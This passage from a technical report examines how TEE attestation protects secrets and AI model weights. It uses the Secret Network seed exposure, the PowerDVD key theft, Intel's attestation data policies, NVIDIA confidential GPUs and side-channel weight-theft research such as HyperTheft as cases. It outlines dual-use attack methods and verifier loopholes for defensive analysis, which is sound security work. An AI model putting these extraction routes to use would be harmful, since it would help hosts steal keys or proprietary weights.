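The users' encryption offered no protection against a later theft of the seed. Let $G$ be a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and $s$ the secret number that the enclaves derived from the seed. The network's public key was $P = sG$. To send a message, a user picked a random number $x$, published $xG$ next to the ciphertext and encrypted the message under a key computed from

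$$xP = x(sG) = s(xG).$$

The user needed $x$ for this calculation and the enclaves needed $s$. Each message had its own $x$, but $s$ stayed the same for years, and the blockchain publicly recorded every $xG$ and encrypted message. Anyone who learned $s$ could therefore decrypt every message ever sent, without having recorded the traffic themselves. This is the lack of forward secrecy described in the previous section.

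Anyone with the seed could read account balances, transfer histories and the hidden contents of NFTs (tokens that represent ownership of a digital item), but could not spend other people's money. Guy Zyskind, chief executive of SCRT Labs, which develops the network, explained in The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) that the network relied on SGX only for privacy. The researchers decrypted only their own transactions and an NFT they had made for the purpose. They say they signed a message with one of the live network's keys to prove they had it, then destroyed the keys.

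### Joining first, extracting later

SGX.Fail divides the attack into two phases. In the "Prepare" phase, the attacker buys an affected computer and registers it as any other operator would. This takes no special skill, but it has to happen while the network still accepts such machines. In the "Exploit" phase, the attacker extracts the seed from the sealed file. This takes expertise, but the attacker can do it at any later time without contacting the network. An attacker who had completed the first phase in time could therefore wait for someone else to write a better tool.

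Some operators may therefore have prepared for the attack without intending to. Someone who joined the network honestly with an affected PC had the sealed seed on disk and could decide years later to decrypt it. People who rented a node from a cloud provider could not do this, but the provider's administrators plausibly could.

| Date | Event | Time from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report ÆPIC Leak privately to Intel | 247 days before |
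| 9 August 2022 | Public disclosure of ÆPIC Leak | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail group confirms that the attack works on Secret Network | 53 days after |
| 4 October 2022 | SCRT Labs freezes registration | 56 days after |
| 2 November 2022 | Registration reopens for unaffected processors | 85 days after |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery for some platforms | 112 days after |
| 1 March 2023 | SCRT Labs rotates the seed | 204 days after |
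| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for the TCB recovery | 210 days after |

The first date comes from SGX.Fail. Borrello and colleagues give 8 December, which shortens the first interval to 244 days.

For 56 days after disclosure, anyone could register a machine with a publicly known flaw and receive the seed, even though exploit code was already public. Without the freeze, this could have continued for 210 days on Intel's original schedule. After hearing from the researchers, Intel moved the date up by 14 weeks, but the wait for popular SGX servers and desktops still lasted until January 2023.

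Intel delays enforcement to give computer makers time to ship patches. It had already postponed enforcement of an earlier set of 2022 updates, which it attributed in a forum notice to feedback from partners and functional problems on some products. Genkin and Garman blame the delay partly on the use of one attestation service for every customer. A network that hands out a master key needs flawed machines rejected at once, but the same service also covers companies that need months to update thousands of PCs.

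Once SCRT Labs knew of the problem, it quickly revoked its own credential at Intel's attestation service, so new nodes could no longer obtain the signed report they needed to register. SGX.Fail suggests that registration could freeze automatically whenever someone discloses a flaw. This would have closed the 56-day gap, but it would not have affected the 247 days before disclosure or any vulnerable machine that had joined earlier and kept the sealed file.

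### How many nodes could have leaked the seed

Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before 4 October were potentially vulnerable. According to their public notice, Secret Network (2022), only about 20 potentially vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own. The developers had linked nearly all the others to known stakeholders they considered harmless, and they were confident that no data had leaked.

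The estimate relied on registrations recorded on the blockchain, but an attacker could get the seed without registering. An operator who already had a non-vulnerable node could locally run the enclave function that admits new members, with a vulnerable machine as the new member. The node's enclave would then encrypt the seed for the vulnerable machine's enclave without publishing anything. The vulnerable machine still needed an attestation from Intel's service before 4 October, but it never had to appear on the network. SCRT Labs called such offline attacks theoretically possible but not plausible in this case, and did not publish its reasons.

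The developers seem more confident than their evidence justifies. Knowing who runs a node does not show what that person did with the sealed file, and Borrello and colleagues warn that exploitation might leave no traces in ordinary logs. The researchers' own statements also differ. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* quotes the team calling all past transactions compromised, while SGX.Fail says only that nobody can know whether an earlier attack took place. SGX.Fail's statement fits the evidence better, though a cautious user would act the same way on either.

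### What the new seed protected

In 2022 the network had no existing way to change its seed, so SCRT Labs built one and first used it in the version 1.7 upgrade of 1 March 2023. According to Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation*, each node that upgraded sent an attestation to a server at SCRT Labs, received a random challenge and returned a second attestation that included the challenge. The server then sent the node the new seed, as a key-release service would send the key for model weights.

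The network has encrypted data under the new seed since that day, so anyone who holds only the old one cannot decrypt that data. The upgrade left earlier state encrypted under the original seed, and according to the documentation, a tool for re-encrypting it is still in development. Re-encryption would not make the old data private again, because anyone could already have copied the old ciphertext from the blockchain.

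The old seed also stayed in use. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues say that node operators deliberately erased it, but the documentation states that every new node receives both seeds because it needs the old one to read older data. SCRT Labs had ejected the vulnerable nodes in November 2022 and deleted their secrets, but that would not have removed any copy an operator had saved elsewhere. Such copies were normal practice, and the Secret Network instructions for the March upgrade told operators to back up their sealed secrets before they began.

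A backup from an unaffected machine can become vulnerable when another flaw is discovered. In August 2023 researchers disclosed Downfall, which leaks data from processor registers that commonly hold AES keys. It affects several generations of Intel chips that were not vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. An operator with one of those chips, old microcode and a backup from March might then have been able to extract the original seed, five months after its replacement.

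Rotation also caused an outage. The new encryption scheme used a counter that each enclave kept in memory, and a bug prevented the counter from resetting. A node that restarted therefore encrypted data differently from the others and crashed. Until this was fixed, existing nodes could not restart and new ones could not join. Operators voted for an emergency upgrade on 4 March (proposal in Secret Network, 2023). An owner who plans to rotate model keys in a crisis would benefit from rehearsing the rotation beforehand.

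Secret Network reacted faster to the next flaw, Downfall. Version 1.7 had introduced 24-hour votes for emergencies (*Secret Network 1.7 Release Notes*), and operators used one to schedule an upgrade for six days after Downfall was disclosed. In 2025, after a different kind of attack, the network suspended new registrations and rotated the seed again.

### How long patches took to reach users

SCRT Labs could refuse vulnerable machines without losing much of its network. A company that sells to the general public has a harder choice, because many of its customers cannot get a patch soon after a flaw is disclosed.

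On the SGX machines of that period, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started, so only microcode loaded by the BIOS (the motherboard's start-up firmware) could raise the security version number in an attestation. Microsoft released Windows updates for three of six major SGX flaws within a week, but took 83 days for the slowest. These updates could install new microcode, but restoring a machine's attestation status required a BIOS update from the computer's maker.

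Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long manufacturers took to release Intel's fixes for the six flaws. They searched every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte, and found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first fix for one of the flaws on a particular product. HP was the fastest, with a median of 25 days after disclosure, and Lenovo was the slowest, at 125 days. The median of the six manufacturers' medians was 52 days.

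These figures are optimistic because the researchers counted only products that eventually received a patch, and measured when the patch became available rather than when owners installed it. Owners usually install BIOS updates by hand, and a failed update can damage the motherboard. The researchers could not measure installation remotely, but they suspected many machines never received the update.

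### PowerDVD and the Blu-ray keys

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs. The discs use a copy-protection system called AACS2, and the player needs secret keys to decrypt them. One of PowerDVD's enclaves attests to CyberLink's server to obtain these keys, which do not come with the program, and then seals them on the PC.

Intel's attestation service reported SGX machines that lacked a required patch as out of date, but CyberLink's server sent them the keys anyway. Rejecting those machines would have stopped some PowerDVD customers from watching films they had paid for, in certain cases permanently. Many customers probably knew nothing about BIOS updates. Few PCs met the hardware requirements to begin with, and Intel had dropped SGX from its newer desktop chips.

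The researchers exploited this policy with Foreshadow, which had been public since August 2018. They extracted the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor and wrote their own version of Intel's signing enclave that would sign any measurements they chose. They then ran CyberLink's key-downloading enclave outside SGX as an ordinary program, so they could read its memory. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this program from a genuine enclave and sent it working keys. The researchers used the keys to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free media player, on a Linux computer without SGX support.

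Intel's recovery worked as designed in this case. Four years after the fix, its service labelled the laptop's attestations as out of date, but the label has no effect if the party releasing the secret ignores it.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advised CyberLink to divide its customers into small groups with different keys. If a pirated film appeared, a tracing feature of AACS 2.1 could help identify the group whose key had leaked, and CyberLink could have that key revoked for future discs. The leaked key would still work on discs already sold. Revocation had worked poorly with the first version of AACS. *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk at a conference of Germany's Chaos Computer Club, describes how the licensing body revoked leaked keys while people kept extracting new ones from software updates and games consoles.

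### How far the two cases apply to model weights

| | Secret Network | PowerDVD | Weights at 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret released after attestation | Consensus seed, 32 bytes | AACS2 keys | Model key, 32 bytes |
| What it decrypts | All messages and state before March 2023 | Films on discs already sold | The 1 TB of weights |
| Who holds the ciphertext | Anyone | Buyers of the discs | Each host |
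| Who could obtain the secret | Anyone with an accepted machine | Anyone with an accepted PC | 20 known customers |
| What a replacement key protects | Later transactions | Later discs | Later deliveries and models |

The most useful parallel is that someone who receives a secret can extract it later. If the owner's policy lets sites seal the model key, each of the 20 hosts is in the same position as an operator who joined Secret Network before the freeze. The PowerDVD case also shows that the owner must enforce its minimum versions even when that shuts out a paying customer.

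Secret Network had registered roughly 500 nodes or more, if the 20 or more vulnerable machines made up 4% of registrations, and strangers could add another for less than a dollar. The owner of the weights, by contrast, has contracts with only 20 host companies and can sue them. This probably makes any one host less likely to attack its machine, though a leading model may also be worth more to a thief than other people's account balances.

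The owner can also keep better records than Secret Network did. Secret Network's enclaves could pass the seed to one another, so an attacker could have avoided the public register. In the running example, only the key-release service hands out the model key, so its log should contain every release as long as the owner's software cannot forward the key. The log could still include a forged attestation like the one CyberLink's server accepted.

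The secrets in these cases were similar in size to a model key, but not to a model's weights. At ÆPIC Leak's rate, extracting a 32-byte key takes about a tenth of a second, while extracting a terabyte of weights would take about 95 years. Erasing the model key straight after loading the weights would therefore have helped an owner against this flaw. Secret Network could not erase its seed, because the enclaves needed it all the time.

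Secret Network and PowerDVD both kept their secrets in sealed files. If a model's owner forbids hosts to store the model key, a host has no sealed file to save. But it can still keep an unpatched machine running with the decrypted weights in memory, and attack it when a suitable exploit appears.

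## 2023–2026: How long flawed hardware keeps passing attestation

On 8 August 2023 Daniel Moghimi, a security researcher at Google, disclosed Downfall, the flaw that put Secret Network's old seed at risk again. Intel had known about it for nearly a year and prepared microcode updates during the embargo. Downfall could expose SGX sealing keys, and it affected many of the Xeon processors in cloud data centers. It is hard to tell whether anyone else found and used the flaw during that year.

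After ÆPIC Leak, services that relied on Intel's verdict had waited months for Intel to mark unpatched machines as out of date. For Downfall, Intel offered the new verification data on the day of disclosure to anyone who requested it with the "early" setting. An owner who used this setting could refuse keys to unpatched machines at once. In August 2023 Intel said the delay for everyone else was usually six to eight weeks.

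### "Early" and "standard" data

Intel has since made the delay much longer. Under its present policy, "early" data commonly appears on the day Intel discloses the flaws and "standard" data 12 months later, according to Intel's documentation for the server that supplies it. A request that doesn't specify either gets the standard data. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives these dates for the latest recoveries:

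| TCB recovery | Disclosure, and "early" data | "Standard" data, the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A TDX machine that has every fix up to recovery 20 but none from recovery 21 therefore counts as up to date under the default settings until February 2027. Intel (2026) rated one of the two groups of flaws that recovery 21 fixes as high severity and listed information disclosure among the possible effects.

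The default data can be more than one recovery behind the early data. Intel tries to carry out two recoveries a year, according to its *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX machines. In March 2026, the early data included recovery 21, while the default data had only reached recovery 18, from November 2024.

Early data can also lag behind disclosure. On 11 August 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw in some Xeon 6 processors with TDX that could expose data. It released microcode the same day, but Intel (2026) said only that a TCB recovery "is planned", without giving a date. Until that recovery, Intel's data will not mark a machine as out of date for lacking this fix under any setting. In a second advisory that day, Intel (2026) described high-severity flaws in the TDX module and recommended updating it, but did not mention a recovery.

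An owner can reject a flawed TDX module without waiting for Intel's list. The attestation includes the module's security version number, so the key-release service can enforce its own minimum, as long as Intel raised that number with the fix.

### Intel's reason for the delay, and the critics' reply

Intel argues that many users cannot patch on the day of disclosure, so a service could refuse a large percentage of its users if every unpatched machine immediately counted as out of date. Intel's older attestation service applied one grace period to everyone, but the present system lets each verifier choose. In *Intel Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel presented the two settings as a way to give customers more choice and urged them to make sure they understood the implications.

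Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, objected on behalf of Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software. Versions of the data that were valid at the same time used to be at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months for the March 2024 recovery and twelve months for the November 2024 recovery. Beekman's main complaint was that a machine's operator could put off security updates for that whole period without the workload's owner being able to tell.

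This could happen even to an owner who wanted the early data. Intel's terms of use do not allow production systems to query its server for every attestation, so operators cache the data. If the key-release service reads from a cache that the host runs, a dishonest host can supply the standard version instead. Intel signs that version and keeps reissuing it, so its signature is genuine and its issue date is recent.

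Each version also has an evaluation number, which goes up with every recovery. To use it, a verifier needs a trustworthy way to learn the latest number. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of recent numbers. The key-release service can now require a minimum, for example 21, and reject any older data no matter who supplied it.

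Intel's reason is good for a product like PowerDVD, which has many customers who may never have heard of a BIOS update. It is much weaker for an owner who has 20 known customers and can phone each of them on the day a flaw is disclosed. The early setting meets most of Beekman's objection for owners who know the setting exists. The default still seems badly suited to secrets that nobody can replace, because an owner who configures nothing keeps accepting flawed hardware for a year after the flaws become public.

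### What a key-release service has to check

The usual starting point is the status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". The verifier computes it from a list of patch levels, sorted with the newest first. Each level sets a minimum for 17 version numbers. Let $m_1, \dots, m_{17}$ be the machine's numbers and $\ell_{j,1}, \dots, \ell_{j,17}$ the minimums for level $j$. The machine gets the status of the first level $j$ for which

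$$m_i \geq \ell_{j,i} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

One old component is enough to give a machine a lower level. In a sample list in Intel's documentation, two levels differ only in the minimum for one component, which is 11 for the newer level and 5 for the older. A machine with a 10 for that component gets the older level, which has the status "OutOfDate" and a date in January 2018, even if everything else is current. For TDX, the verifier also compares the version numbers of the TDX module.

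The same attestation can be up to date under the default data and out of date under the early data on the same day.

| Check | What it lets the owner reject | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Machines below the newest level on the list | An old list gives an old answer |
| Date of the patch level | Machines that have gone without updates for too long | Treats minor and serious flaws alike |
| List of security advisories | Machines with particular known flaws | May be incomplete |
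| Minimum evaluation number | Old lists from a host or a cache | The owner has to raise it after each recovery |

An owner can use the date to set its own grace period. Intel publishes sample policies for Trust Authority, its hosted verification service, which always applies the newest data. One sample accepts an out-of-date machine until seven months after the date of its patch level. If that level dates from 12 August 2025, the machine passes until 12 March 2026, 30 days after the disclosure of recovery 21. A machine with a newer level would pass for longer, although the new flaw is just as dangerous on it. Counting the grace period from disclosure would treat all 20 sites equally.

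According to a comment in the same sample code, a machine must be both up to date and within the seven months, but the code accepts a machine that meets either condition. An owner who copied the sample and trusted the comment would have a much looser policy than intended.

Caching adds further delay. Verification data expires 30 days after download, so a service that fetches early data once a month can still use the old list up to 30 days after disclosure. Intel's verification library can also accept expired data if the verifier ignores the warning. A key-release service for weights should fetch new data on the day of each disclosure and refuse expired data.

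Owners also need to know when Intel's support for a processor ends. Intel stops assessing a processor for vulnerabilities when its servicing lifetime ends, so nobody may be looking for the flaws that would trigger a recovery. Intel explains in a notice to verifiers that, at the next recovery after that date, the early data stops giving the processor any positive result. Intel describes this behavior only for requests that use the early setting or the newest evaluation number, so an owner on default settings could go on sending model keys to an unsupported chip for about another year.

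### Errors in the verification data

Even an owner who checks everything relies on Intel's data and software being right, and both have had errors.

Some errors could make attestation too lenient. In August 2023, Intel's server returned either updated or old data for the same processor, depending on whether the processor's hexadecimal code was in lowercase or uppercase in the request. A service that used the wrong case could have accepted machines without the Downfall fix while its operator believed it was using early data.

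Another error made the checks too strict. In mid-May 2025 Intel published data for recovery 19 that required a BIOS update on some SGX machines where microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, the moderator, Scott_R_Intel, called this "over-enforcing" and announced a correction for 8 August, almost three months later. The mistake affected only verifiers that used the early setting or requested number 19, so the most careful owners could have turned away customers who had patched correctly.

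The longest-running error was in the advisory list. Starting with the November 2024 recovery, Intel's verification library left out advisories about the TDX module. In Intel's example, the library listed five advisories for an out-of-date machine when it should have listed seven. As a workaround, Intel added the missing entries to another part of the data, but this did not help when the TDX module was the only outdated component. The problem remained in recovery 20, for which Intel named three advisories that might be missing. The status and date were correct throughout.

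The effect depends on the owner's policy. An owner who demands "UpToDate" would have lost only some detail about what to fix. But if the owner accepts out-of-date machines unless the advisory list includes a flaw that lets hosts read memory, a machine with an old TDX module could have passed because the relevant advisory was missing. The workaround would not have covered a site that skipped Recovery 21 but was otherwise current, because Recovery 21 fixes only the TDX module.

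Intel corrected the library in version 1.24, in late 2025. In August 2026 it published a medium-severity advisory for versions 1.14 to 1.23 because they omit security-relevant information (Intel, 2026). This appears to be the same error. It is safer to use the advisory list as an additional reason to reject a machine than as a reason to accept one.

### Version checks for AMD and NVIDIA

AMD leaves more of the decision to the owner, with no 12-month default to override. The owner can raise the minimum firmware versions in the release policy the same day AMD publishes a fix. A site with older firmware cannot fake the new version numbers, because the chip's signing key depends on them.

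But AMD's certificates for old versions stay valid for years, so nothing changes unless the owner updates the policy. An owner who forgets to update an Intel policy still gets the new requirement after 12 months, but one who forgets to update an AMD policy may never get it. The owner also has to work out which versions fix which flaw on each generation of processor.

Comparing a confidential GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's signed reference values exposes altered firmware immediately. It may not expose old firmware, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for each firmware and driver version, and an old version still matches its own. The owner therefore needs to require a minimum version for GPUs too.

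NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate of an individual GPU whose attestation key has leaked. That GPU then fails attestation the next time it requests the model key, unless the verifier relies on a cached revocation status. Revocation helps only after NVIDIA learns which chip's key leaked, so it does not stop a host that extracts a key and uses it undetected.

In the running example, each site has both a CPU and GPUs to attest, and the service should refuse the key if either fails. The slower of the two checks determines how long a flawed machine keeps getting keys.

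### The exposure window at the 20 sites

The exposure window of a site that never patches has three parts. Let $t_0$ be the day somebody first discovers the flaw, $t_1$ the day of public disclosure, $t_2$ the day the owner's service starts to reject unpatched machines, and $t_3$ the day the site's running model shuts down. The length of the window is

$$T = (t_1 - t_0) + (t_2 - t_1) + (t_3 - t_2).$$

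If the site received the model key after $t_0$, its window starts on the day it received the key. Installing the fix ends the window early.

Disclosure often comes months after discovery, as it did for Downfall (nearly a year), ÆPIC Leak (247 days) and Foreshadow (about seven months). For recovery 21, Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that Google and Intel engineers examined TDX over five months in 2025 and found five vulnerabilities. Intel published them on 10 February 2026, so the engineers had known about them for at least six weeks. These figures count from the first discovery that became public, and someone else may have found the same flaw earlier without reporting it.

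The interval from disclosure to enforcement depends on the owner's settings, as described above.

The last interval exists because a running model doesn't need another key until it restarts. Recovery 20 required a BIOS update on many TDX servers, so honest operators had to restart them and the models had to request their keys again. The TDX module update in recovery 21 can take effect without a restart if the host's software supports it. A dishonest host can skip both updates and keep the machine running.

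Suppose all 20 sites received the model key before anyone found the flaw, and 350 days pass between discovery and disclosure, roughly as with Downfall. The sites never patch. The policy forbids them to store the key, and each restarts its model at least every 60 days. In the last column of the table, the owner's software instead stops the model after a day unless the machine passes a new attestation. The entries give the longest window each arrangement allows.

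| | Default data, monthly download | Early data, monthly download | Early data, same-day download | Early data, same-day download, daily attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to disclosure | 350 days | 350 days | 350 days | 350 days |
| Disclosure to enforcement | 395 days | 30 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| Enforcement to shutdown | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days | 1 day |
| Window per site | 805 days | 440 days | 410 days | 351 days |
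| All 20 sites together | 16,100 site-days | 8,800 site-days | 8,200 site-days | 7,020 site-days |

The strictest arrangement removes 56% of the site-days. Of the 7,020 that remain, 7,000 come before the flaw is disclosed, when the owner has no reason to reject anyone and Intel's data still lists the machines as up to date.

Site-days are a crude measure, though, because a day after disclosure is much more dangerous than a day before it. Before disclosure only a few people know about the flaw, and afterwards anyone can read how it works and perhaps download a tool. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each host has a 0.01% chance per 30 days of stealing the weights before disclosure and a 1% chance afterwards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 20 hosts steals them is

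$$1 - 0.9999^{\,a} \times 0.99^{\,b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of 30-day periods before and after disclosure, added up over all the sites. This gives about 95% for the default settings, 47% for early data with monthly downloads, 35% with same-day downloads and 3% with daily attestation as well.

At these rates, the verifier settings make a very large difference. But about 2.3 percentage points of the last 3% come from the 350 days before disclosure, a period no version check can shorten. If a capable attacker already knew about the flaw at the start, the true figure could be far higher, and the owner's settings would do little to reduce it.

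Strictness also hurts honest customers. In the earlier study of BIOS updates by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, manufacturers typically took 52 days to release a fix. If patches took that long here and the sites' 60-day restarts were evenly spread, about 17 of the 20 sites would have to restart before they could patch, losing the model until the update arrived. With daily attestation, all 20 would lose it within a day. Updates to the TDX module alone can be quicker because they don't need a new BIOS.

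An owner might therefore allow a short grace period. With daily attestation, a 14-day grace period would raise the chance of a theft from 3% to about 12% under the same assumed rates. Owners can't know the real rates, but before the next disclosure they can set the length of the grace period and write it into their customer contracts.

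## 2023–2026: Proprietary models delivered to customers' confidential GPUs

Secret Network and PowerDVD could do all their secret calculations on a CPU. A large language model needs GPUs, and until 2023 no GPU could attest to a remote owner or hide its memory from the host. Designers who wanted to protect a model therefore ran a small but essential part of the work in a TEE and the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still describes this split as the mainstream approach, partly because confidential GPUs are hard to get. It also reports weaknesses in one version of the split for language models.

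*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) presented the design of the H100, the first confidential GPU, in July 2023, when NVIDIA opened a private preview. NVIDIA made the H100's confidential computing feature generally available in February 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024).

That release gave each confidential virtual machine a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory. The 1 TB model in the running example would have needed 13 H100s. Later releases let one virtual machine use several GPUs. NVIDIA says its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

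### The encrypted link and its session key

The virtual machine and the GPU share a session key and exchange encrypted data through the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. They use AES-GCM, a standard method that combines each message $P$ with a keystream $S$. The sender computes $S$ from the session key and a number that it must never use twice. If the same number did encrypt two messages, the host could combine the ciphertexts:

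$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (P_1 \oplus S) \oplus (P_2 \oplus S) = P_1 \oplus P_2.$$

A host that already knew $P_1$, for example because it had supplied that input, could then calculate $P_2$, which might be part of the weights. One key can therefore protect only a limited amount of traffic, and NVIDIA promised confidentiality for the H100 only up to the limits of the AES-GCM standard.

Replacing the session key regularly, known as key rotation, avoids those limits. But NVIDIA says in its release notes for the 580 driver series that B200s do not support key rotation in the mode that gives each virtual machine one GPU. In that mode a single key presumably encrypts everything from the loading of the weights to shutdown, so a host that recorded the loading could decrypt the recording with that key if it were stolen months later.

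### Why the CPU's virtual machine receives the model key

Inside the GPU, a firewall blocks the host's access to memory. How easily a host could physically tamper with the memory connections depends partly on the GPU model. The H100's memory chips sit in the same package as the processor. The RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA also supports for confidential computing, has them on the circuit board, where the wires are easier to reach.

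In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the key-release service sends the model key to the confidential virtual machine, which runs the model server and decrypts the model files. The GPU does not request the key. The virtual machine also runs the GPU driver, and the host runs no NVIDIA driver.

A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose the model key even if the GPU has no flaw. Erasing the key after loading removes only part of the risk, because an attacker who later takes over the virtual machine can make the GPU copy the weights back.

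### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In June 2026 NVIDIA issued the current version of a reference architecture, a recommended design for running proprietary models on customers' own machines. One edition covers ordinary virtual machines. The other covers Kubernetes, software that schedules programs across many machines. In that edition, each confidential group of programs runs inside its own small virtual machine. NVIDIA says the model provider "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code" under this design.

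NVIDIA divides the work among several parties and specifies what each should be unable to reach. The most important for the weights are these:

| NVIDIA's role | In the running example | What the party should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The owner | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Enterprise data owner | The customer | Readable weights or the model key |
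| Platform operator | The customer's data-center staff, or a contractor | Readable weights, the model key or the running machine's decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | A company such as Fortanix | The model key, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Key-release authority | The owner, or a company both sides accept | Administrator access to the host or virtual machine, by default |

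The release follows the sequence described earlier, but the key-release service may run on the customer's premises. In NVIDIA's version, the owner loads the model key and the policy into a key manager there. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version built with Fortanix's products, in which the owner controls the policy for the model key and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability.

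This arrangement keeps the service running if the customer's internet connection fails, but it puts the model key in the customer's building before any attestation. NVIDIA's threat model does not cover a compromised key-release administrator. An owner who distrusts the host would therefore want the key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and enforces rules on their use. Fortanix (2025) advertised such a module as part of its on-premises product with NVIDIA. The owner would also want the release log copied continuously to its own systems, since a log the customer controls is poor evidence against the customer.

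Sites with no outside connection are harder still. NVIDIA recommends storing the reference values for GPU firmware at such sites in advance. Someone then has to carry in every update, including a higher minimum version or an order to disable the model key. Until then, the site checks its machines against old data.

The design also depends on the owner to build the virtual machine's image carefully and secure it. NVIDIA wants the image to contain only what the model needs, with remote login disabled. After every change to the image, the owner has to approve new measurements before production keys become available again.

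NVIDIA validated the Fortanix version on a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The GPUs have about 760 GiB (roughly 816 GB) of memory in total, so the example's 1 TB model would not fit on one such server without compression.

### How the design handles failures

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests to run before a deployment goes live. The tester changes the image, tampers with the launch settings, switches off the GPU's confidential mode or lets the verification data expire. In each case, the virtual machine should fail to get a key. If the key manager is down, the model should not start. The first test of a correct setup uses a sample key, so a configuration mistake at that stage doesn't expose the real one.

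In another test, the owner disables the model key, and the expected result is that decryption "fails during boot or startup". A model that is already running has passed that point, so the test does not show that disabling the key would stop it. NVIDIA says operators of the Fortanix version should monitor regular attestation signals, called heartbeats. The owner needs to receive these signals too, because the operator is one of the parties the owner wants to hide the weights from.

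NVIDIA's operating instructions also cover restarts, firmware changes, revoked verification data, key rotation and an emergency stop to key release. These procedures determine whether a site can run the model or obtain another key.

### What "exclusive control" leaves out

NVIDIA's threat model is narrower than the phrase "exclusive control" suggests. It covers administrators who read a virtual machine's memory with ordinary tools, attach a debugger or take unencrypted weights from a disk. It excludes side channels, physical attacks and vulnerable model-serving code inside the virtual machine.

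The exclusions are awkward because the customer holds the machines, and NVIDIA says in a separate article that theft by the infrastructure's owner is the biggest risk for model providers.

NVIDIA discloses the exclusions, but a hurried reader could miss them. In the Kubernetes edition, *Limitations and Open Questions* mentions only container software, machine configuration and runtime support. The exclusions that matter most for the weights are in the threat model chapter.

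### HyperTheft and later attacks on weights

Researchers had already used a side channel to steal neural networks from a TEE. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, attacked networks protected by AMD's SEV, the family of technologies that includes SEV-SNP. They relied on a property of its memory encryption. If a program writes the same value $m$ to the same address $a$ twice, the processor produces the same ciphertext both times:

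$$C = E_k(a, m).$$

A host that can read the ciphertext does not learn $m$, but it can see when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. These patterns depend on the network's calculations, and therefore on its weights.

The researchers fed the patterns to a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. Those weights made a new network behave like the victim model. They may differ from the original weights, so the attack copies the model's behavior but may not reproduce the weight file.

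Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with test accuracies between 77% and 97%. The attack worked on several versions of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and on networks compiled into standalone programs. The attacker didn't need valid input data or knowledge of the network's structure. The stolen weights also helped with further attacks, such as extracting training data or finding bits in memory that, if changed, would badly damage the original model.

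HyperTheft exploits leakage from the running model, so deleting the model key after loading, which would have helped against ÆPIC Leak, does not stop it. This is good evidence that weights can leak from a TEE without anyone stealing a key. But the attack was not demonstrated on anything close to a trillion-parameter language model, so it is weak evidence that a customer could use this method on a frontier model today. The hypernetwork would have to output a trillion weights, or some compressed form of them. A confidential GPU would also do most of the arithmetic in its own memory, where a host watching the CPU's encrypted memory cannot see it.

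*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reported a different attack, on Intel SGX. A neural network applies an activation function to the output of each artificial neuron. The researchers used partial records of an enclave's memory accesses to recover weights and biases (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums). They compared this with stealing a model through repeated queries, which takes around 100 per parameter even for simple classifiers. At that rate, a trillion parameters would need $10^{14}$ queries, or about 3,200 years at 1,000 queries per second. Attackers can use side channels to reduce the number of queries.

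According to the same paper, developers have hardened cryptographic libraries against side channels but have given less attention to machine-learning libraries. An owner could reduce some of these leaks by writing model-serving code whose memory accesses do not depend on secret values, though this code would probably run more slowly.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) argues that extracting weights by measuring a chip's power consumption is harder than people think. It cites earlier work with more worrying conclusions, including *BarraCUDA*, which reported that small GPUs made for use outside data centers do leak weights. Even if weights are hard to extract this way, the model key is an ordinary cipher key, and attackers have used power measurements to recover such keys for decades, so an owner would have to protect the key separately.

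### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for attaching release conditions to a model. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, told Pogorelec (2026) that "WCM protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer preview includes Python software and 91 test cases.

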